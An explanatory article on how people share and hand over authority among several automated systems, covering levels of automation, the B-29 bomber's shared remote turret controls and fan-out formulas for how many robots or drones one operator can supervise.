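# How People Divide Control Among Several Automated Systems Under Load

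## What does it mean to share out authority among several automated systems?

Supervisory control is the practice of setting goals for automated systems, watching them and intervening when needed, instead of operating them by hand. One person often supervises several systems at once. A military operator may supervise a group of drones, a remote assistant a fleet of driverless cars, and a programmer a batch of AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Each system works alone for a while and then needs a decision from somebody. The people who design and run these arrangements have to settle who may command each system, how that authority passes from one person or machine to another, and what happens when several systems need a decision at once. The problem dates back at least to the Second World War, when gunners in the B-29 bomber shared a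 set of remotely controlled turrets.

A made-up case shows the parts of the problem. An operator on shore supervises four unmanned aircraft searching the sea for a missing boat. The aircraft are named North, South, East and West after the sectors they cover. North's software marks an orange shape on the water, and a request to leave the search pattern and descend appears on the operator's screen. At the same moment, a message arrives showing that South's battery is draining faster than planned. South can turn back now or fly the last leg of its pattern and land with almost no charge left. East and West send nothing. A rescue ship is on its way, and an officer aboard can use a console to steer any of the aircraft within radio range.

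The operator decides which aircraft gets her attention for the next half minute. If she studies North's picture first, South keeps using its battery.

Who may command North is a separate question, because the officer on the ship also has a console. If both people may steer it and neither has precedence, North can receive contradictory orders, or none because each assumes the other is in control. One remedy is to give one person first call, the standing right to take a system before anyone else. Another is to agree on the words used in a handover, when control passes from one person or machine to another. Airline pilots do this when one announces that he is taking control and the other confirms it.

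People also decide what each aircraft may do on its own. If someone had let South turn back automatically below a set battery level, the operator would have had one request to handle instead of two. People usually make this decision long before the flight, when they have time to think. It is a form of delegation, which means giving a system a goal, a plan or limits and letting it carry out the task.

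The last decision, which is easy to forget, is when control returns. Suppose the officer takes control of North to inspect the orange shape and finds that it is a crate. Control could return to the operator when the officer releases North, after a fixed time, or when the operator takes it back. Until someone decides which, North circles over the crate instead of searching its sector.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

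Authority is the right to command a system or to let it act. It differs from the ability to do so and from responsibility for the result. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues treat the relations among these terms as central to human control of AI-based systems in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. In the search case, the officer has authority over North but cannot command it while it is beyond the range of the ship's radio. South's computer is able to fly the aircraft home but has no authority to start. The operator is responsible for all four aircraft, including the two she is not looking at.

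A sensible rule is that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. This rule is harder to follow than it looks because ability depends partly on having enough time. When two requests arrive together, the operator has the same authority and responsibility as before but is less able to handle both, so a fair arrangement may become unfair within minutes.

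The right to control an aircraft is separate from the right to change who controls it, so a designer can give a machine wide freedom to act without letting it reassign control. North's software might hand the aircraft over to the ship as soon as the ship comes into range, or it might only propose the switch and wait for the operator to confirm.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five roles for the supervisor, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. The roles typically come in that order, and how much the supervisor intervenes depends on how well she planned and instructed. The order is easy to follow with one aircraft, but with four, the operator is intervening with South when she should be monitoring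 East and perhaps drawing up a new plan for North.

### Why timing matters as well as number

Workload is the share of a person's time and mental capacity that the current tasks demand. Supervisors can have very little of it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) opens by observing that automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. However, the work that remains in these jobs arrives unevenly.

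Suppose an operator supervises four aircraft, and each needs two minutes of her attention in every twenty. Together they take up 40 per cent of her time. If the requests come five minutes apart, none of them waits. If all four come together, the last one waits six minutes and the average wait is three, although the total work is the same. She could take on a fifth aircraft and still keep none waiting if the requests came four minutes apart.

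Average workload alone does not determine fan-out, the number of systems one person can keep working at an acceptable level. Real requests also don't arrive evenly spaced. A squall that drains one system's battery drains the others too, so the operator is busiest when the weather is worst.

Handling a request in two minutes also depends on her already knowing what the aircraft has been doing. This is part of situation awareness, which means knowing what each system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. For South, she would need to know the battery reading, that it is too low for a safe last leg, and where the aircraft will be when she has finished with North. A supervisor who has to work this out from the screen needs more than two minutes, so the other requests wait longer.

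Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an "automation conundrum": as designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know the critical facts and less able to take over by hand. Draper and van Breda, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO group's report on uninhabited vehicles, point out that once vehicles can make some decisions on their own, their operators also have to judge quickly whether each decision was appropriate and how it affects the whole mission.

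### Ten levels and four stages

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human formerly performed. This definition doesn't specify how much control the human keeps. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, proposed a ten-level scale for this. The table below paraphrases the later version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), as Chen and colleagues adapted it, and applies each level to South's battery.

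| Level | What the computer does | South's battery is running low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The operator notices the reading and flies South home by hand |
| 2 | Sets out the full range of options | The screen lists every possible landing place and route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two: return now, or finish the leg |
| 4 | Puts forward one option | "Return now" appears, and the operator enters the route |
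| 5 | Carries out its option if the person approves | She presses a key and South turns back |
| 6 | Carries out its option unless the person vetoes it in time | South turns back after thirty seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | South turns back and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she queries South's status |
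| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | She may or may not find out |
| 10 | Acts and disregards the person | South flies home whatever she does |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in whose permission counts, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to a busy supervisor. At level 5, management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time. The two are nearly the same for an operator with one aircraft and nothing else to do, since she will look at each proposal either way. If she is too busy to respond, the aircraft waits under consent but goes ahead under exception, so under exception the machine decides more as she gets busier. The choice should therefore depend on whether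 less harm comes from holding an unanswered proposal or from carrying it out. Exception suits a decision such as turning for home a few minutes early, which loses some search time. If North carried a single inflatable raft, most people would want a human to approve the drop.

The ten levels describe choosing and carrying out an action. Much of what automation does comes earlier. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages, modelled on the way people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set the amount of automation separately at each stage. The four search aircraft might look like this:

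| | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Camera sweeps by itself | Software marks likely objects | Operator must approve any change of course | Autopilot flies |
| South | Sensors log the battery | Software works out the remaining range | Operator picks from two options | Autopilot flies; operator lands it by hand |
| East | Operator chooses when and where to take pictures | Operator studies the pictures | Operator makes every change of plan | Autopilot flies |
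| West | Camera sweeps by itself | Software marks likely objects | Software changes course unless the operator vetoes | Autopilot flies and lands |

The description "highly automated aircraft" leaves out nearly everything the operator needs to know. North needs the operator to judge a picture, and South needs a choice between two routes. West is quiet because its software has found nothing, but the operator can learn nothing from East's silence, because nobody has looked at its pictures and the missing boat could be in one of them. Parasuraman and colleagues give this kind of consequence as their reason for choosing levels of automation with care. They point out that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

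The settings can change during a flight. With adaptive automation, the system changes its own share of the work in response to load or events. For example, it might move South from consent to exception whenever two requests are open at once. With adaptable automation, the operator makes these changes, and researchers still disagree about which arrangement serves her better. She could also change all four aircraft at once by calling a play, a named group behaviour arranged beforehand.

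### The objection to a single scale

Suppose the operator approves South's return at ten past two. This leaves a gap in the search, so West's software plans a new course to cover it and gives her thirty seconds to veto the change. The new course passes through the altitude to which North has just requested permission to descend. With one keypress, she has dealt with one request, created another with a deadline, and changed the right answer to a third. Each aircraft was at a defensible level of automation, but no level in either table describes how approving one aircraft's request affects the others.

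The main complaint against levels of automation is that a single scale hides how tasks interact. Writing from inside the FAA, Kaliardos (2022) argues in *Enough Fluff* that treating automation as one dimension hides important detail, and that the function a machine performs is at least a second dimension. His example is the car industry's six levels of self-driving. Driving involves three functions: speed control, steering and the response to events. Each function has a normal and a fallback mode, each mode may or may not include a check that conditions suit it, and each divides into deciding and acting. These distinctions give 24 states, without counting how the states combine or whether a person or a machine handles each. He adds that when the FAA's specialists approve a new aircraft, they examine potentially hundreds of functions and how those functions affect one another, without using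 automation categories.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites an FAA working group's finding that several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale. The paper also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone there found the concept of levels useful, and nobody did. Jamieson and Skraaning's most serious criticism is that the levels do not predict how people will perform in complex work. Only four of the 18 studies in the best-known pooled analysis included participants who weren't students.

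Defenders of the levels have replied in different ways. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents them as an answer to the popular 1970s notion that a system was either automated or not, and notes that they were never intended as design guidance in the 1978 report. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, wants to keep the levels and add fuller descriptions of how people respond to each. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a trade-off model can address some of the doubts about using the levels in design. The model combines level and stage into one "degree of automation", and a higher degree helps while the automation works but hurts when it fails.

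Sheridan gives the soundest of these replies and concedes most of the point. The levels describe one decision by one machine well. "South is at level 5 for turning back" is clear, short and useful to an operator coming on shift. A finer description of how she responds to that setting, or a trade-off curve for South, would still leave out how South's return affects West.

Some questions about several machines and several people do not fit on the scale. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single "meta-agent" that represents them all. They also had to ask whether one crew member should handle the exchanges with the machines or the whole crew should share them. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

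## How did B-29 gunners share control of five turrets?

The designers of the B-29, an American heavy bomber, had to decide which gunner should control which turret. The aircraft had five gun turrets and five gunners. The gunners aimed through sights inside the fuselage, and four of them could fire more than one turret.

### Guns outside, gunners inside

In earlier heavy bombers such as the B-17, gunners worked at open positions or in unheated turrets, where the temperature could fall to 40 degrees below zero. Moore's *Fire Control System for the B-29* traces the B-29's remotely controlled turrets to the Army's demand for a pressurised cabin. The designers made the turrets smaller and moved the gunners into the cabin, so that they would not have to pressurise a revolving turret with a man in it. *B-29 Central Fire Control Computer*, from Glenn's Computer Museum, lists lower drag and easier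 maintenance among the benefits.

A gunner sitting inside a turret clearly controls it. The B-29 instead sent electrical signals from the sights to the guns. A switch could connect a turret to a different sight, so the crew needed rules about who could use each turret.

The Air Corps first gave the work on the B-29's turrets to Sperry, whose system would have had gunners aim through periscopes. Problems with the periscopes and hydraulic turrets ended that plan in April 1942. General Electric's system, in which each gunner looked directly at the target through his sight, became the standard.

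Moving the gunner away from the gun made aiming harder, and each sighting station had a computer to make up for it. This was an electromechanical device the size of a suitcase, and it made three corrections:

- **Ballistics:** gravity pulls a bullet down, and the air slows it and pushes it off line.
- **Lead:** the target moves while the bullet is in flight. Moore puts the necessary lead at up to 200 yards.
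- **Parallax:** the sight and the guns are in different places. Suppose a turret is ten yards behind the sight and a fighter is directly off the wingtip. If the guns point exactly parallel to the sight, the bullets pass ten yards behind the point the gunner is aiming at.

Henry, in a magazine history of the system, describes how the gunner supplied the computer with data. The gunner identified the enemy aircraft and dialled in its wingspan. He then held a dot of light on the aircraft and turned a wheel until a ring of dots just enclosed its wings, which gave the range. Two gyroscopes on the sight measured how fast he was turning the sight, and the navigator entered the airspeed, altitude and temperature. If a computer failed, the gunner could bypass it and fire without its corrections.

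The turrets had very little independence. The machinery calculated the aim and moved the guns, but the gunner found the target and decided when to fire. Controlling a second turret added little tracking work because both turrets followed the same sight, but this also meant the second turret couldn't engage a different fighter. Whoever divided up the turrets had to choose between concentrating fire and covering more of the sky. Two turrets on one sight aimed four machine guns at one attacker, while the same turrets on separate sights could engage two attackers with two guns each.

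### First call and secondary control

A gunner with primary control of a turret, also called first call, could take it at any time. A gunner with secondary control could take it only after the gunner with primary control had released it. A detailed post in the forum thread *B-29 Superfortress Gun System Controls?* gives these definitions, citing the system's technical order of December 1944.

The gunners' handbook, General Electric's *B-29 gunner's information file* (1944), included charts of primary and secondary control. Stockton Field Aviation Museum's *B-29 Remote Control System* reproduces them because the allocation still confuses people. The table below follows Henry and the forum post, which agree on all five turrets.

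| Turret | First call | Secondary control |
|---|---|---|
| Upper forward | Nose gunner | Top gunner |
| Lower forward | Nose gunner | Either side gunner |
| Upper rear | Top gunner | Nobody |
| Lower rear | The two side gunners, who shared it | Nobody else |
| Tail | Tail gunner | Either side gunner |

The nose gunner was the bombardier, who put his gunsight away during the bombing run. The War Department's *B-29 Remote Control Turret System* (1945), a manual entry written for bombardiers, confirms the two forward rows and explains that first call on both forward turrets gave the nose gunner the most firepower against an attack from ahead.

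The side gunners had the most complicated position. A left/right switch within reach of both men determined which of them had first call on the lower rear turret. Each could also use the lower forward and tail turrets when the gunners with first call on them released them, although Henry notes that a side gunner could operate only two turrets at once. According to the forum post, one side gunner might fire the lower forward turret while his partner fired the lower rear and tail turrets.

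The table lists nobody but the top gunner who could fire the upper rear turret if he was out of action. That does not quite fit a common claim for the system, that losing a sighting station did not mean losing a turret's firepower. PBase, a photo-sharing site, quotes this claim from the manual, and Moore and Henry make much the same point. The claim holds for both forward turrets and the tail, and the lower rear turret had two possible users.

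### The nose gunner's switches

The nose gunner had a transfer switch for each forward turret, marked IN and OUT. While aiming, he also held down an action switch on the sight with his palm. The War Department's example begins with one fighter coming in high and another coming in low. The table shows who controls each turret as the nose gunner works the switches. Its last row follows from the rule of first call.

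| What the nose gunner does | Upper forward switch | Lower forward switch | Action switch | Who has the upper forward turret | Who has the lower forward turret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both turrets | IN | IN | Held | Nose gunner | Nose gunner |
| Gives up the lower turret to meet the low attack | IN | OUT | Held | Nose gunner | A side gunner |
| Lets go of the action switch | IN | OUT | Released | Top gunner | A side gunner |
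| Presses the action switch again | IN | OUT | Held | Nose gunner | A side gunner |

The nose gunner controlled a turret only if its transfer switch was IN and he was holding the action switch. Otherwise, the turret went to the gunner with secondary control. In the third row, the upper switch is still IN, but the top gunner has the upper turret because the nose gunner has let go of the action switch. Letting go would also have released the lower turret if its switch had still been IN.

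The transfer switch let the nose gunner keep one turret and give up the other. The action switch, which Moore calls a "dead man's switch," passed a gunner's turrets to other gunners if he was wounded and lost his grip, without anyone touching a transfer switch. He therefore lost authority over his turrets at the same moment he lost the ability to use them.

That design assumed that a gunner who let go of the action switch had stopped fighting. According to the forum post, gunners also released the switch when swinging the sight towards a new target, so that the computer would not treat the swing as tracking. If the nose gunner did this with both transfer switches IN, the War Department's rule would have given his turrets to other gunners until he pressed the switch again, just as if he had been wounded.

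The transfer switch determined which turret the nose gunner gave up, but not which side gunner got the lower turret. In the manual, that turret goes only to "one of the side gunners." The gunner on the side nearer the fighter was the obvious choice, but if both had fighters in view, they had to talk to decide who would take it.

### The top gunner as coordinator

Henry and Moore both compare the top gunner, officially called the fire control officer, to a quarterback, the American football player who directs his team's attack. The gunner sat under a transparent dome in a tall seat known as the barber's chair, and his was the only sighting station that could turn full circle. This gave him the best view for deciding which attack needed more guns.

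He had first call only on the upper rear turret. He could use the upper forward turret when the nose gunner released it, and could never fire the lower turrets or the tail. Neither Henry nor Moore mentions a switch that let him reassign a turret from one gunner to another. One man who trained for the post in 1945 recalled, in a comment under an online copy of the War Department manual, that the control panel for all the gunners was in front of him. He warned that some of his memories were a little distorted. Unless the panel let its operator reassign turrets, he had to persuade the other gunners over the interphone, the aircraft's internal telephone system.

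He also had his own sight to operate, so he was busy tracking fighters during heavy attacks, when the crew most needed him to coordinate them.

### What could go wrong in a handover

A turret followed whichever sight controlled it, so after a handover it swung round to where the new gunner was aiming. If his thumb was already on the trigger, it fired as it swung. The War Department warned bombardiers that the guns would then "spray bullets into your own formation". Henry describes cams that stopped the guns, except those in the tail mount, from firing when they pointed at the bomber's own wings or tail, but the cams did not protect other bombers flying alongside.

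This could easily happen to a careful gunner. Suppose the right side gunner is firing the lower rear turret at a fighter when the nose gunner switches the lower forward turret to OUT. The right gunner can use the extra turret because he already has a target, but he receives it with his trigger already pressed. The gunner best able to use another turret was therefore often the most dangerous one to give it to.

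The War Department's remedy was to require a gunner to give a warning over the interphone before giving up a turret. This depended on the other man hearing the warning. *Human Factors in Military Efficiency* (1946), the National Defense Research Committee's account of its wartime psychologists' work, reports that loud noise in military aircraft often made normal speech unintelligible over the interphone. The noise entered the speaker's microphone along with his voice and leaked past the listener's earphones.

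The psychologists surveyed aircrews who had no voice training but were otherwise ready for combat. These crews repeated 40 per cent of their interphone messages at least once and never acknowledged many others. The figure is for aircrews in general, not B-29 crews, and it covers all kinds of message. A short stock phrase probably got through more often than a long report.

Gunners had little time to repeat a warning. In the committee's sample of film from B-29 gunnery practice, about 50 attacks lasted about six minutes in total, or roughly seven seconds each. If a warning took two seconds to say and the nose gunner had to say it twice, more than half of the attack would be over before the side gunner got control of the turret.

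The National Defense Research Committee compared men returning from combat with cadets in training and found no significant difference in how well listeners understood them. The psychologists' first speech course, based on the experience of college speech teachers, failed completely. A later course drilled students for about four hours in speaking loudly, slowly and clearly in a room filled with aircraft noise. Among 543 gunners at one training centre, the share of words that listeners heard correctly rose from 68 to 82 per cent. Air Force directives later required the training for all aircrew preparing in the United States, so some B-29 crews probably did better than the 40 per cent figure suggests.

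The warning procedure had gaps even when everyone could hear. Under the manual, only the man giving up the turret had to speak, whereas airline pilots complete a handover when the second pilot confirms it. Without a reply, the nose gunner could not know whether the side gunner had taken his thumb off the trigger. The manual also has no warning for taking a turret back, although the nose gunner had first call and could do so in the middle of a colleague's burst. The action switch was meant to release the turret if a gunner fell unconscious or died, and in that case he could not give the warning.

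A circuit that held fire until the guns had lined up with the new sight would have dealt with all these cases. It would also have briefly delayed the new gunner's fire. That delay mattered in a seven-second attack, but the risk to the other bombers mattered too.

### What the psychologists tested

In July 1944 the Army Air Forces asked the committee's Applied Psychology Panel to find out what equipment an average gunner could use effectively in combat. A team worked on the B-29 at Laredo Army Air Field in Texas from that September until the war ended. They studied one gunner at a time. The panel says it did no experiments on teamwork between gunners or the switches it involved, so its results don't show whether first call, secondary control or the spoken warning worked well.

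The studies show that a gunner already had a lot to do when he controlled only one turret. He turned the whole sight to track the target from side to side and rotated a handwheel to track it up and down. He also adjusted the range with his right hand and had to choose when to fire.

In the experiment on triggering, using the trigger disturbed the gunners' aim. The 34 gunners practised against filmed attacks for 23 days and then took five days of tests. The researchers divided the recordings into slices of about an eighth of a second and looked for sudden jerks in the up-and-down tracking. Among ten gunnery-school graduates, jerks appeared in 22 per cent of the slices in which a man pressed or released the trigger and in 7 per cent of the other slices.

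Surprisingly, the men did not choose good moments to fire. Their average error in framing the target's wings was 46 units while firing and 47 while not firing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each man pressed the trigger in a rough rhythm of his own, whatever the target was doing. The panel concluded that tracking and ranging took up so much of a gunner's attention that firing had become semi-automatic, and that the task might have reached the limit of what a person can handle.

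This finding makes the warning rule look weaker, though the panel did not apply it to handovers. A gunner who presses the trigger by habit would find it hard to stop because a colleague is about to give him a turret. The panel recommended that gunners hold the trigger down continuously once they had started firing, with an automatic device to break the fire into bursts if the guns needed it. This would have given an overloaded gunner one less decision to make, but it might have added to the danger by making his thumb more likely to be on the trigger when a new turret began to swing.

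Other experiments tried to make the sight easier to use. The team designed new hand controls that reduced the interference between tracking, ranging and firing, and tested them on 30 men with no gunnery experience. In the first four days, the men were on target in direction, height and range at the same time 21.7 per cent of the time with the new controls and 17.6 per cent with the standard ones. This small advantage lasted throughout the experiment. The men did not use the trigger, and the panel thought the gap would have been wider if they had.

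One study tested slewing, or swinging the sight quickly onto a target. When the researchers did not strictly control how the sight reached the target, the leads that different computers calculated for the same course could differ by up to 20 mils in the first three or four seconds. At 900 yards, the system's effective range, that is about 18 yards. A gunner who took over a turret and turned to a new fighter could therefore spend half of a seven-second attack with unreliable aim. The panel doubted that training would fix this, because a man under attack from several directions would swing his sight by the shortest path.

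In training studies on ranging, the National Defense Research Committee compared two groups of 12 beginners, one coached and one not, with ten graduates of a gunnery school. At the start, the graduates did no better than the beginners, and all three groups misjudged range by about 20 per cent. Practice with a daily score cut the error to about 10 per cent, and coaching added little. In both fast and slow attacks, the men tended to overestimate the range early and underestimate it near the end, which, like the trigger rhythm, looked more like a habit than a response to the target.

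Film from 250 gunners in the last stage of training before combat showed worse results. Depending on the exercise and the session, between half and nearly three-quarters of the attacks scored zero, meaning the gunner never had the right aim and range at the same time. The researchers admitted that they had set the standard too strictly. Men who had gone through the ranging experiment did better with live ammunition. They fired 15,000 rounds at a towed glider, and about 31 per cent passed within ten yards of it. But the researchers had no comparable figures for men with ordinary Army training.

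### The combat record

Henry reports from the Army Air Forces' statistical digest that B-29s destroyed 914 enemy aircraft in the air and lost 72 of their own to enemy aircraft from August 1944 to August 1945, in more than 31,000 combat sorties. The ratio of nearly 13 victories for every loss looks like strong evidence for the whole system, though most sorties involved neither. B-29s averaged one victory in about 34 sorties and one loss in about 430.

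The figures cannot show that sharing the turrets helped, because no group of B-29s flew with each turret fixed to one gunner for comparison. According to Henry, the computers alone gave the guns 50% more range than manually sighted ones. They would have done so however the turrets were assigned. The bomber was also fast and could fly above many fighters. If the enemy's defence was weak or badly placed, losses would have been low regardless of who controlled the turrets.

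Victories are also hard to count. When several gunners fire at one fighter, each may believe he shot it down, and the B-29's system made this more likely by letting several gunners aim at the same attacker. The totals also don't record how often control of a turret passed between gunners, whether a handover came in time, or whether any bullets hit a neighbouring bomber. We could learn far more about shared control from counts of those events than from the 914 victories.

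Many B-29s flew without most of the system. According to Moore, the Army Air Forces removed guns and fire-control equipment for the night firebombing of Japanese cities in March 1945. Japan had few effective night fighters, and removing the equipment let the bombers carry more fuel and bombs. The aircraft modified to drop atomic bombs kept only their tail guns, because planners expected the Japanese not to waste effort on a group of three aircraft. Sorties like these can lower the loss rate without any gunner transferring control of a turret to another.

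Frank Farrell, a side gunner in the Korean War, told the Stockton Field Aviation Museum that his crew kept 100 rounds in the lower rear turret despite an order to remove all but the tail guns for low-level night missions. He recalled that on two nights the left gunner aimed at the flash of a night fighter's guns and shot the fighter down. The crew claimed neither victory because they feared a court martial.

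## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

A B-29 gunner could handle only one sight, because he had to keep aiming it while he fired. An operator whose robot drives by itself for three minutes after each instruction can spend most of that time on other robots. How many robots she can manage depends on how long she can leave each one and how long she must spend on it when she returns. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University turned this idea into a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

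### The basic formula

The formula needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system performs acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose a robot has a neglect time of 180 seconds and an interaction time of 30. Once the operator has dealt with it, she has 180 seconds before it needs her again, enough for six other robots at 30 seconds each. Counting the original robot, that makes seven:

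FO = NT / IT + 1 = 180 / 30 + 1 = 7

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the number of robots one person can supervise by comparing the time needed to attend to every robot once with the length of one robot's cycle. At 30 seconds per robot, a round of seven takes 210 seconds, which is exactly one cycle, so the operator never rests and no robot waits. An eighth robot would lengthen the round to 240 seconds, and every robot would spend 30 of those seconds below the acceptable level of performance.

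Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) had reached the same result from "robot attention demand", the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. In the example, the fraction is 30 / (30 + 180), or one-seventh, and fan-out is its inverse.

The papers define their terms differently, which can change the answer. Crandall and colleagues count interaction as lasting until the robot reaches peak performance, rather than acceptable performance. If the extra improvement takes another 15 seconds, fan-out falls from seven to five, unless reaching peak performance also lets the robot run for longer. Olsen and Goodrich use "interaction effort", which has no units because much of the interaction happens in the operator's head, and an observer can't tell whether she is thinking about a robot or daydreaming.

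Olsen and Wood also dropped neglect time in *Fan-out* (2004). They had tried to measure it by giving a robot a random starting point and goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. The results were too high, because real users redirected robots before the robots got stuck and didn't trust them with distant goals. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is FO = AT / IT.

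In the example, a robot that keeps working while the operator instructs it has an activity time of 210 seconds, and fan-out is again seven. If the robot stands still during the interaction, its activity time is 180 seconds and fan-out is six, because this version counts only the robots that are moving.

### A test with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula in a series of races. Eight people sat at identical workstations and competed for prizes by finding ten targets in a maze. Each had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone was likely to use, and guided them by dragging each robot's goal around the screen. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

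All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently. In the table, the percentages are obstacle densities in the maze, and the last column comes from a race on a low-resolution display that forced people to scroll.

| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
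| Bounce | Bounces off and tries to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | Works out a path around the obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

One person could therefore supervise one robot or nine, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen.

The experimenters could not time the interactions directly, so they calculated interaction effort as AT / FO and checked whether it stayed the same for all three robots, as it should if the controls were the same. In the maze with 35 per cent obstacles, the values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. These values are fair evidence that fan-out rises in proportion to activity time. They are weaker evidence that fan-out equals AT / IT, because they would have been just as constant if people could manage only half that many robots.

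The formula did worse when fan-out was close to one. Scrolling raised the calculated effort by 46 per cent for the simple robots but by about 25 per cent for the others. Users could barely keep one simple robot moving, and they spent most of their time entering commands and very little of it planning.

Motivation also affected fan-out. In earlier individual sessions, some paid students didn't seriously try to finish quickly, and fan-out was much lower than in the races. A figure from a short contest with prizes may be too high for someone working an eight-hour shift.

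### Adding the time that systems spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each system the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A vehicle may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because she has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs her. They add the two together as waiting time (WT):

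FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding 30 seconds of waiting to the earlier example lowers the estimated fan-out from seven to 180 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 4, even though the robots and the operator's speed at each task have not changed.

The length of the queue depends on when the calls arrive, as it did with the four search aircraft. Suppose each system calls at random, once every 200 seconds on average, and each call takes the operator 20 seconds on average. Each system then uses a tenth of her time and leaves her free for the other 180 seconds, so the basic formula gives 180 / 20 + 1 = 10 systems.

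The simplest model of a queue with one server gives the average wait as:

Wait = average time per call × share of time busy / share of time free

With six systems, the operator is busy 60 per cent of the time, and the average wait is 20 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 30 seconds. The model assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are short but a few are long, and that the operator takes them in order of arrival and loses no time switching. It also assumes that systems keep making new calls while they wait, as an aircraft waiting for permission to descend might if its battery ran low.

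Other systems, such as a robot stopped at a wall or an AI agent that has halted to ask a question, may make no further requests until somebody responds. The last column of the table shows the average wait if each system makes no new requests until the operator has dealt with it and then runs for another 180 seconds on average.

| Systems | Share of time busy if waiting systems keep calling | Average wait if they keep calling | Average wait if they go silent |
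|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 30 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 80 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 180 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | 40 seconds |

If systems keep generating requests while they wait for the operator, adding a ninth system more than doubles the average wait, and with ten the operator never catches up. The basic formula's maximum is the point at which the queue becomes unmanageable.

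The silent systems make fewer calls because they spend less time working, so the short waits that make them look much easier to supervise are slightly misleading. With ten of them, about seven and a half are working at any moment, and the tenth adds only half a system's worth of work.

The queueing example also raises two problems for Cummings and Mitchell's formula. One is that waiting time depends on how many systems the operator already has. For the same operator and the same kind of system, the formula gives a fan-out of 4.6 if we measure waiting time with six systems that keep calling (30 seconds), but 1.9 if we measure it with nine (180 seconds).

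The other problem is that a vehicle usually queues because the operator is working on a different one, so adding its wait to her interaction time counts that work twice. Adding the wait makes more sense when it comes from lost situation awareness, because then a vehicle needs help and she isn't helping any of them. Cummings and Mitchell defend the formula by arguing that both delays are time that should have gone into the interaction. They also say that it sets an upper limit and doesn't predict exactly how many vehicles a person can control. But counting some of her time twice lowers the estimate, so the formula may set the limit too low.

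### Where the waiting came from in an experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each of their 12 participants supervised four identical unmanned aircraft. Nine of the 12 were reserve officer trainees or serving officers, and nine had some experience as pilots. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the delays in seconds don't translate directly to a real mission.

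The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves. The participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- **Manual:** a text table listed each aircraft's schedule and the next expected action.
- **Passive:** a coloured timeline showed the same information.
- **Active:** the timeline also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and the computer recommended changes to the schedule.
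- **Superactive:** the computer armed and fired under management by exception, with 30 seconds for a veto.

People took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting an aircraft in trouble to sending it a solution. Delays from queueing averaged 35 seconds, and delays from lost situation awareness averaged 263.7 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of the total delay, including interaction time, in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. For example, people forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it.

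In the busier session, including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. If the same cuts applied to the earlier example, the operator could supervise about two to four robots instead of seven.

Management by exception had the smallest cut, 36 per cent. The operator did not have to approve every shot, but she still had to notice when an aircraft was heading for the wrong place.

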